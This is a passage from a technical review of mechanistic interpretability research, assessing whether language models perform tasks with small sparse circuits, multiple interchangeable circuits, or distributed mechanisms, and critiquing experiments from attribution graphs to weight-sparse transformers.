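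*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied both methods to six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The circuit found by an automated method therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the task.

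### Neurons and learned features

Attention heads and whole layers are large units, and many researchers have assumed that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful as smaller ones. So they often train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then use these entries as the features of a circuit.

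In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Arora and colleagues compared such features with ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, for example choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Some sentences had a distracting second noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the top-ranked ones on 40 other pairs while mean-ablating the rest. About 200 of the model's about 459,000 neurons, less than 0.05%, reproduced nearly all of its preference for the right verb, and ablating those 200 removed nearly all of it.

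Arora and colleagues identify two reasons why neurons looked much worse than sparse-autoencoder features in earlier comparisons. First, previous work took its "neurons" from the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream, after the layer has mixed its neurons' activities together. Measuring each neuron before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers suggest this is because the layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons significant in a way that the coordinates of the mixed vector are not. Second, previous work used integrated gradients, and replacing them with RelP closed most of the remaining gap.

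The 2026 circuits from Arora and colleagues look larger when measured in connections instead of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They also left all the attention heads running, whereas the 2022 name-task experiments selected a small set of heads and left all the neurons running.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution and sorted the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activity of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.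 These results are good evidence that the model answers in two steps, with different neurons involved in each. But the 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to interpret.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the average task circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 2,242 neurons or 226 sparse-autoencoder features, and removing either did similar damage. The selection rule explains much of this difference in size, which seems to contradict the finding that neurons and features are equally sparse. For each example, the experiment kept the top tenth of all 239,616 neurons, but only the top tenth of the 10,700 to 31,100 features that differed between the two prompts, so the neuron circuits started out roughly ten times larger. The experiment shows that removing a few hundred features is enough to do the damage, but it doesn't show that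 the same damage requires removing 2,242 neurons.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. It uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

Researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Each active feature is a node, and each arrow gives how much one feature contributes to another or to the final score. To make the contributions add up, they hold the attention weights fixed at their values on that prompt, so the graph can show that a head moved "Texas" to the last position but not why the head attended to "Texas". Anthropic researchers traced the Dallas question this way in 2025, and Arora and colleagues found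 matching groups of neurons in a different model, without a transcoder.

A transcoder never predicts a layer's output exactly, so the graph also needs error nodes to make up the difference. Suppose a layer raises the score of "Austin" by 1.0, and a few features account for 0.7 of that. The other 0.3 goes into an error node that has no description. The graph may look sparse because it has few features, even though the 0.3 comes from thousands of neurons counted as one node.

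Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In the Gemma experiment, the share of variance they left unexplained ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at one of the last. The experiment also kept each error at its value from the intact run, so the errors could still carry information about the answer after the features representing it were removed.

### Splitting the weights into sparse pieces

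Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take their units from the weights of the trained model instead. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. For an input $h$, the matrix's output becomes

$$hW \approx \sum_i (h\cdot a_i)\,b_i$$

where $a_i$ is a column of $A$ and $b_i$ is a row of $B$. Each term is a unit that reads from a few coordinates, computes one number and writes it to a few other coordinates. A researcher can score or ablate it like a neuron. The fitting procedure limits the total number of non-zero entries and minimizes the error on inputs that the model actually receives.

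The method preserved the model's behaviour as well as transcoders did, with less than 1% of the data transcoders need for training. Yan and colleagues found that, at equal replacement quality, it also needed fewer units and fewer active connections to reach the same targets for sufficiency and necessity. They tested models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B on tasks that included the name task. Factorizations that reproduce the matrix exactly but have dense connections didn't give the same advantage, so the advantage comes from the sparse connections and not from factorization alone.

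This is encouraging for the sparse account because it concerns ordinary models, the largest of which is far bigger than GPT-2. But most of the experiments replaced a single matrix and left the rest of the network unchanged. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, after retraining the non-zero values to keep errors from accumulating, but they measured each circuit against the replacement model rather than the original. The result shows that ordinary weights have a good sparse approximation in which circuits are compact, but not that the original network performs each task with those few units.

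### Many small circuits in the same neurons

A small mechanism can also look widespread because it shares its neurons with many others. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* describes how to pack $T$ small networks into a large one that has far fewer neurons than they have in total. This works only if few of the small networks, say $k$, are active on any one input.

Each small network gets its own random directions in the large network's residual stream. These directions overlap slightly, so an active network interferes slightly with the others. About $\log M$ of the $M$ neurons in a large layer represent each small neuron, and every large neuron represents neurons from many small networks. The large network recovers a small neuron's value by averaging the values of the large neurons that represent it. A few of these may be wrong because another active network is using them, but the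 average stays close to the right value.

If the large network has a residual stream of width $D$, and each small one has $m$ neurons per layer and a stream of width $d$, the interference in one layer grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{kTmd\log M}{MD}}$$

Keeping it below a fixed tolerance allows about $MD/(kmd)$ small networks, ignoring constants and the logarithm. If each small network had its own neurons, there would be room for only $M/m$. Since $MD$ and $md$ are proportional to the numbers of weights, the number of small networks that fit depends on the number of weights rather than the number of neurons, and the large network needs $N \approx kTn$ parameters to hold $T$ networks of $n$ parameters each.

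For example, suppose a large network has 10,000 neurons per layer and a stream of width 2,500. Each small network has 20 neurons per layer and a stream of width 5, and five small networks are active at a time. The large network can hold 500 small networks if they don't share neurons. The formula gives 50,000, or about 5,000 with the logarithm included. With 5,000, about nine large neurons stand in for each small neuron, so each small network uses about 180 large neurons per layer, and each large neuron serves about 90 small networks.

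Suppose a researcher ablates the large neurons one at a time. Each ablation removes only a ninth of one small neuron's signal, so it has little effect, even if the small network is a strict chain in which every step is necessary. Averaged over many inputs, every large neuron also seems to matter slightly for dozens of unrelated tasks. The network looks like an ensemble, and at the level of large neurons it partly is one, because nine of them are averaged to produce a single value. The sparse circuit exists among the small neurons, which the researcher can't see without knowing which large neurons to average.

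Some of the original mathematics was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) points out that errors grow too much across several layers in the original construction, and changes the construction to prevent this. According to a note now on the original post, the mistakes don't change its main conclusions very much. The numbers in the example are therefore only a rough guide to what a deep network could hold. The later work keeps the idea of spreading one signal over several neurons. In *Rotations in Superposition*, the signal that marks a small circuit as active occupies six pairs of neurons, and no two circuits share more than one neuron.

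The construction proves that such networks are possible, but not that training produces them. Apollo Research says that real networks probably don't work exactly this way, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the right way to encourage it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that constructions of this kind generally rely on sparse weights, whereas the toy model it studies has dense circuits. Superposition therefore explains how the sparse account could be true despite evidence of widespread activity, but its defenders still have to find the small circuits. Parameter decomposition methods try to split a network's weights into such circuits.

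### Testing six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score on an input should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
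- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

Two of the six circuits came from transformers that programmers had built to run a known algorithm, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. In very small transformers, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The name circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three.

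These failures don't all count against the sparse account. A circuit that fails minimality has unnecessary parts, so the real one may be smaller. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, without much loss of faithfulness. Failing independence is more serious, because it means the rest of the model still has information related to the task. But even a weak statistical relation is enough to fail this test. Passing the equivalence or independence test is not strong evidence either, since Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests would miss a real difference.

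Two easier tests compared the circuits with random ones. The name and year circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. So although the discovered circuits don't fully account for their tasks, they include connections that matter much more than most.

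Damage alone is poor evidence. On the name and year tasks, replacing the circuit's values with those from another prompt hurt performance more than replacing the whole model's values. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so some of the damage was what Li and Janson call spoofing.

### Consistency and specificity

If every task needed the same components, a circuit could pass such tests and still reveal little about its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* checks for this. It lists the top 10% of units by attribution for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defines the task's circuit as the units in at least half of those lists. It measures consistency, the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit, and specificity, how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's is.

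| Unit | Consistency (median) | Specificity (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

These figures are for integrated gradients and zero ablation, and the pattern was the same with RelP and with mean ablation. Heads and blocks recur from example to example, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Neurons recur less, but removing a task's own neuron circuit hurts performance more than removing another task's.

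The lack of specificity among large units is partly a result of the method. The smaller Gemma models have 234 heads and MLP blocks, so each example's list has 24 places, and MLP blocks fill nearly all of them. There are only 26 MLP blocks, so any two lists made up entirely of them must share at least 22. Removing that many would probably ruin any task. The Llama and Qwen models have more components and less overlap, but they show almost no specificity either. Addition was an exception. Removing the components that its circuit didn't share with another task's circuit reduced its accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

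The neuron results give the sparse account more support. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit contains less than 1% of the neurons. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on three question-answering tasks. Removing another task's circuit eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on those three. A small and fairly specific set of neurons was therefore necessary for each of the four tasks. But that set was only a small part of what mattered on each example, which weakens the claim that a single small set performs the whole task.

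The name task shows how both can happen. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 sparse-autoencoder features recurred in at least half of the examples, and removing them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. The paper concludes that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Either a fixed circuit or a collection of narrow rules, each for its own names, could produce this pattern. In a fixed circuit, the same attention heads can copy "Mary" in one sentence and "Gary" in the next, while different features represent the two names.

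## Can several different circuits do the same task in one model?

Most circuit searches stop once they find one circuit that works. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a search that continues after finding the first. In GPT-2 small, it found two circuits for the name task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each picks the right name in every test sentence with the rest of the model switched off. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit.

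The paper presents this as evidence against what it calls the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, the assumption that a model does each task with one mechanism or nearly one. If the paper is right, the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified are one of many sets that can do the task. But a subset of a network can do a task in isolation even if the whole network doesn't use it, so the full model may not use both circuits.

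### A search that avoids earlier circuits

The search treats GPT-2 small as about 32,500 connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Each connection $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, and the search keeps the connection with probability $\sigma(l_e)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Connections that it drops carry zeros. The model's own weights never change. The search adjusts only the numbers $l_e$, to minimize

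$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}+\frac{\lambda_s}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\sigma(l_e)+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}+\frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

The fidelity term is low when the circuit picks the right name. The sum over all connections $E$ penalizes large circuits. The completeness term penalizes a circuit if the leftover connections can still do the task. The last sum covers only $R$, the connections in circuits found earlier, so it penalizes reusing them. The $\lambda$s set how much each penalty counts. Everything except the last sum comes from an earlier method, DiscoGP, which uses the term "sheaf" for a circuit that works in isolation.

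The two circuits share 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected by chance for unrelated circuits of these sizes. Without the overlap penalty, two runs from different random starting points shared 292 connections, about ten times the 27 expected by chance. The search therefore tends to find the same connections unless overlap is penalized. Of the components that appear in either of the two circuits found with the penalty, 64% appear in both, so the circuits differ mostly in how those components are connected.

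The search found similar pairs for eight other benchmarks, most of them about grammar and one about completing Python documentation. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 100% and overlap from 5% to 11%. In Pythia-160M, a model from another family, the circuits for the name task were larger (about 2,200 connections) and right only about 80% of the time.

Other search methods also return different circuits on different runs, but how different depends on the test a circuit must pass. Edge Pruning produced name-task circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to pick the right name. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word, the lowest overlap was 34%. ACDC removes connections one at a time. When only the order in which it examined the heads in each layer changed, its circuits shared 29% of their connections if removed connections carried values from another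 prompt, and 4% if they carried zeros.

The paper attributes the greater agreement in Edge Pruning to the stricter objective and calls the stability "seeming". Another reading is that the loose criterion accepts circuits that the model doesn't use, since a circuit that reproduces all of the model's probabilities is probably closer to what the model normally does.

### Eleven connections, then three

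With the overlap penalty on, 20 runs of the search gave circuits that averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy on the name task. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The paper concludes that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

The paper's own results are partly evidence against this. Twenty unrelated sets of this size would cover about 14,000 connections and almost certainly have none in common, but these circuits share 11. More importantly, those 11 connections are enough on their own to get over 90% of the sentences right. The other 900 or so connections in each circuit add less than ten percentage points of accuracy. An overlap percentage counts every connection equally, so it mostly measures these other connections, which are the ones that vary between circuits.

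The researchers then searched within the 11 connections and found three that reach 86.7% on their own. These three form a single path from the input to the neurons of the first layer, then to the value input of one attention head in the second-to-last layer (head 10.7, counting from zero), and then to the output.

Wang and colleagues classed this head as one of the two negative name movers, which lower Mary's score in the intact model. It is therefore strange to find it at the centre of a circuit that chooses "Mary". A likely explanation is that the three-connection circuit leaves out the head's query and key inputs, which normally determine where it attends, so it has to attend equally to every position. If the head lowers the score of each name it attends to, it lowers John's twice and Mary's once, leaving Mary's score higher. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right,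 the circuit gets the answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

Removing any one of these three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. In isolation the connections form a chain, but they can't be acting only as a chain in the full model, because a chain would fail as soon as one link was cut. Since 31% is well below chance, the damaged model mostly chooses the wrong name, which a loss of information about the names wouldn't explain by itself.

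Deleting the three connections from the 20 circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and when the researchers banned these connections from the search, it failed to find circuits with more than 80% accuracy. But circuits without them did work when the researchers split the task by word order, with one search for sentences like "Mary and John … John gave" and another for "John and Mary … John gave". The paper concludes that no component is indispensable. Splitting the task weakens this evidence, because with a fixed word order the answer is always the first name or always the second. A circuit can then get every sentence right without detecting which name occurs twice, the ability the task is meant to test.

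### What is left after removing the first circuit

Call the two original circuits A and B. Removing A from the full model deletes 3.6% of the model's connections but leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections (93%). The model's accuracy is then 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Removing B instead gives 45.8%. If B were a second mechanism running alongside A, the model should still do fairly well without A.

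The simplest explanation is that both circuits depend on something in the 96 connections they share. The search failed without the three-connection core, so A and B very probably both contain it. Removing those three connections is also enough to break the full model. If so, A and B aren't independent mechanisms, because both rely on the same core.

B might also fail because of the connections around it. The search tested B with all other connections set to zero, so B's components received input only from one another. With A removed, they also receive input from about 30,000 connections outside B, and the search didn't require B to work under those conditions. Removing only the 1,062 connections that belong to A but not B, while keeping the 96 shared ones, would separate the two explanations. If accuracy stays high, B fails because it loses the shared connections. The paper doesn't report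 this test.

The completeness term makes it hard to avoid a low score after removing a circuit. If the model had two independent mechanisms for the task, removing one would leave the other working, and the completeness term would penalize that result. To satisfy the term, a circuit has to include something that every alternative needs, or something whose loss disrupts the alternatives. The search is therefore biased against the independent mechanisms it is meant to find.

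The paper mainly shows that the alternative circuits work when nearly everything else is set to zero, which never happens in normal operation. This is limited evidence for its claim that they are "already present and active during standard model operation", unlike backup heads, which start to contribute when others fail. The collapse after removing A may also be partly what Li and Janson call spoofing, which is damage caused by the zeros rather than by the missing information.

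The search tunes about 32,500 on-off choices to make one name outscore another. With that much freedom, it might assemble a working circuit from parts that have nothing to do with the task. Running the search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights would help show how often this happens, but the paper reports no such control.

### The Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis

The paper attributes its results to a language model having so many subsets of connections that some very different ones are bound to produce nearly the same scores. Suppose 40 connections each add 0.1 to Mary's lead over John, for a total of 4. Any 20 of them give a lead of 2, and so do the other 20, so both halves choose "Mary" without sharing a connection. A search could report either half as the circuit, although the model uses all 40.

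The formal argument has three steps. It begins by treating the effect of a circuit $C$ on the scores for a prompt $x$ as a sum over its connections:

$$z^{C}(x)\approx z(x)+\sum_{e\in C}J_e(x)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the full model's scores and $J_e(x)$ is the estimated effect of keeping connection $e$.

Next comes a counting argument. Divide the space of possible sums into cells of width $\delta$. If no connection has an effect larger than $B$, circuits with $s$ connections can fall into at most

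$$K=\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}$$

cells, where $D$ is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of scores per prompt. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits share a cell, and their sums differ by at most $\delta$. If the cells are crowded enough, two circuits in the same cell must also have little overlap.

The last step uses the decision margin to turn nearly equal scores into identical answers. If the right word leads by 3 points and a circuit changes no score by more than 1.4, the right word still leads by at least 0.2.

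All this holds only if the contributions add up without the rescaling that real transformers apply, every prompt has a minimum margin, and the effects of connections are nearly linear. The paper calls these assumptions mild, but linearity is a strong assumption when a circuit drops 97% of the connections, because linear estimates are often far off even for a single component.

The counting argument also covers only a few prompts. If each circuit has 1,000 of 32,500 connections, and all that matters for each prompt is which of 100 levels Mary's lead falls into, the argument can guarantee a pair of circuits with an overlap of 4.1% or less for only about six prompts. Such pairs may still exist for thousands of prompts, but counting alone doesn't explain why.

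The proof also has a gap. The counting argument shows that two circuits in the same cell are close to each other, but not that they are close to the full model, so they could agree and both be wrong. The paper fills this gap by assuming that every pruned circuit's scores stay close to the full model's, which is most of what it needed to prove. The example with 40 connections is still a reasonable account of how non-uniqueness could arise, but the theorem adds little to it.

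### Tiny networks in which researchers can check every explanation

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could test every circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network of this shape has 18 connections if it has a single output, and so only about 262,000 subsets of connections.

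Méloux and colleagues borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters the data can pin down uniquely. They asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network pin down one explanation, and found that they fail to do so at four levels:

- Several circuits reproduce the network's answers without any errors.
- A single circuit has several valid interpretations, meaning that researchers can read its neurons as different logic gates and each reading fits their activity.
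- Several algorithms match the network's internal steps perfectly.
- A single algorithm matches several different groups of neurons.

For example, one algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed with a perfect score.

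This result avoids one weakness of the GPT-2 experiments, because the swaps take place inside the whole network instead of an isolated piece of it. But XOR has only four inputs. A subset of the network that gave arbitrary answers would get all four right one time in 16, so thousands of subsets might pass by luck. This is much less likely on a language task with thousands of prompts. The tiny networks prove that the usual standards can't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how many competing explanations a language model would have.

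Méloux and colleagues discuss the option of accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. Researchers who want a single explanation could instead adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

### Phantom specialization

Circuits that look different may also be doing the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten distracting words. It then reads the first five again and must predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in all.

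At first sight, the models seem to use different circuits for rare and common words. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (38.5% versus 36.6% in the largest model). In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare words were also larger.

To test whether these differences matter, the researchers took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit and added them to the core that all five conditions share. If the connections were specialized, they should help mainly with their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. The benefit to other bands was 81% of the benefit to their own in the smallest model and 93% to 97% in the rest. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. When the researchers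 repeated the extraction on fresh examples from the same band, they mostly got different "band-specific" connections, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared all three times.

The paper calls this mismatch phantom specialization, because the circuits differ in structure but the tests found no difference in what they compute. A test on the full models supports this. The researchers replaced the model's internal vector at the last position with the vector from a prompt in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

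This negative result is informative only if the method can detect real differences. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on neurons. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore tell two mechanisms apart when they exist. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer between bands.

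These experiments also show that keeping only the connections found in every circuit is a risky way to look for a common core. In the largest Pythia model, connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those in at least three of the five recovered nearly all of it. If a search sometimes misses useful connections, the intersection shrinks as runs are added, even if the underlying mechanism is the same. For the same reason, the 11 connections common to 20 GPT-2 circuits probably understate what those circuits share.

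According to the paper, circuits can vary because the search is noisy, because one computation has several minimal descriptions, or because the model contains real alternatives. Its results clearly show that the search is noisy, but they can't distinguish between the other two explanations. That would require targeted removal of several circuits from the same model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* has the same limitation, but it treats structurally different circuits as competing mechanisms.

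### Which hypotheses does non-uniqueness favour?

The strong sparse-circuit hypothesis fits these results badly because, even if the name-task circuits share a core, most of the connections around it are interchangeable. A weaker version, in which a task has a few bottlenecks and many optional components, fits better.

Voting and reservoir accounts both predict that many different subsets will work. In the invented networks described earlier, a random half of the independent voters, or of the reservoir's features with small readout weights, still gets a little over 90% right. A search that only checks answers would find non-overlapping circuits in both networks but wouldn't distinguish them. Researchers would also need to know whether the features would exist without training on the task, which they can't learn by comparing subsets of one finished model.

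The collapse after removing circuit A is a problem for both accounts in their simplest form. Losing 3.6% of a hundred equal voters would lower accuracy by about a fifth of a percentage point, but the actual drop was more than 50 points. To explain a drop that large, a few voters would need far more influence than the rest, or the readout would need large weights that cancel one another.

The copying experiments also provide evidence about lookup. Connections found with rare words were useful for common ones too, which would be unexpected if separate sets of rules handled the two. But the circuits consist of links between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so different neurons in the same block could still hold different rules, and none of the 75 circuits would show it.

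## Do models trained with few connections compute in small circuits?

GPT-2 and Pythia were trained with no limit on which connections they could use, so researchers have to work out afterwards which ones matter for a task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. They then looked for circuits in these models.

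### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, most with eight layers, trained on Python code. Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps only the largest ones in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share kept shrinks gradually, in most cases over the first half of training. The sparsest models end up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

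Two other design features affect how to interpret the results. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, at most a quarter of the values can be non-zero. The models also have a separate dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The sparse weights therefore don't have to memorize common pairs, but some simple lookup happens outside the circuits.

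In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says he chose to restrict weights because it is a simple way to guarantee that features interact sparsely, with no interference weights (connections that exist only because unrelated features overlap). He calls the cost of training such models "terrible".

### Pruning a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=".

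Each node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For each task, the pruning method learns an on-off switch for every node and applies the same settings to all prompts and word positions. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text. The method looks for the fewest nodes that keep the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

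### How one circuit closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, however many words come between. The circuit for this task works as follows:

1. The opening quote writes to the residual stream, using one channel for single quotes and another for double quotes.
2. In the first layer, two neurons read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds. The other is a type classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
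3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to choose where to attend and the classifier as the value to copy. The last token sends the same query whatever the string contains, so the head always goes back to the opening quote.
4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs the task almost perfectly. This is very close to what the sparse-circuit hypothesis describes.

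It is also one of the neatest examples. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed nodes that the pruning had missed. Their circuit for counting brackets is less tidy. In outline, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. This outline has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges.

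Even so, the outline predicted mistakes that the full, unpruned model makes. An average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should misjudge nesting in long lists, and it does. An unmatched bracket in a comment also makes it close a simple list with two brackets. These tests support the explanation without removing anything from the model.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

The main comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that predict ordinary code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

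That figure counts edges, which favours sparse models. Suppose a circuit contains 20 places that read from the stream and 20 neurons they feed. A dense model has all 400 possible edges between them, while a sparse model might have only 20, so its circuit would count as 20 times smaller with the same number of nodes.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found a difference of this kind in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, retrained the rest, and looked for the circuit behind each class of image. Compared with the original model's circuits, these had about a third as many weights after 70% removal and about a ninth as many after 90%, but slightly more nodes.

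Edge counting probably doesn't explain the whole result for language models, though. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on short stories, counting nodes rather than edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

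Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task. This is strong evidence against a broad vote, in which losing a dozen voters out of thousands would hardly matter. It is less precise evidence for the nine edges in the diagram, because removing a node also removes its other connections, and the four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model.

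Yan and colleagues got weaker results when they trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small to compare with their own method. On the name task and a Python documentation task, removing the circuits they found in this model hardly lowered the score, or even raised it. But only about 68% of the model's weights were zero, so this was a much milder form of sparsity.

### The price of sparsity

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. Longer training improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger, so the circuits may be small partly because the models have learned little.

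Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips multiply dense blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. In the harder tasks, concepts were also partly spread over several nodes that had other functions. Wider models might fix this, or a little superposition may be useful. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

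### Does the model use the circuit that pruning finds?

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them shouldn't change performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with any other value it takes on ordinary text shouldn't change performance either. Holding the node at its average tests only a weaker version of the second requirement. In early experiments, the full version was much harder to satisfy.

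They argue that this isn't a serious problem, because pushing a model into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than help. But pruning searches through thousands of nodes for a combination that works, so it may find the rare cases where the unusual state does help. Drori's experiments suggest that this happens:

- **A nonsense task:** Drori asked for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is", but uses "when" if the name is female. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about ten.
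- **Missing attention:** In the full model, one head attends from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, and works only because the remaining nodes respond to little except names.
- **Changed roles:** One node is positive for male names in the full model, but negative for female names in the circuit.
- **Different behaviour on new inputs:** In a simplified name task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the pruning examples paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced that shortcut. The full model can't rely on it, because it gets 81% of same-gender sentences right.

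Pruning can also make a vote look like a small circuit. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.05 to the right word's lead, for a total of 5. Ten of them alone would give a lead of 0.5, or a 62% probability for the right word against one rival. But if turning off the other 90 shrinks the residual stream, the model's final rescaling can amplify the remaining ten and bring the lead back towards 5. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its values from the full model, circuits became much larger. Gao and colleagues fit an extra scale and shift to the pruned model's scores, which could hide a vote in the same way. They say it is unclear whether this is principled. This makes their necessity test important, because removing ten such nodes from the full model would lower the lead only from 5 to 4.5.

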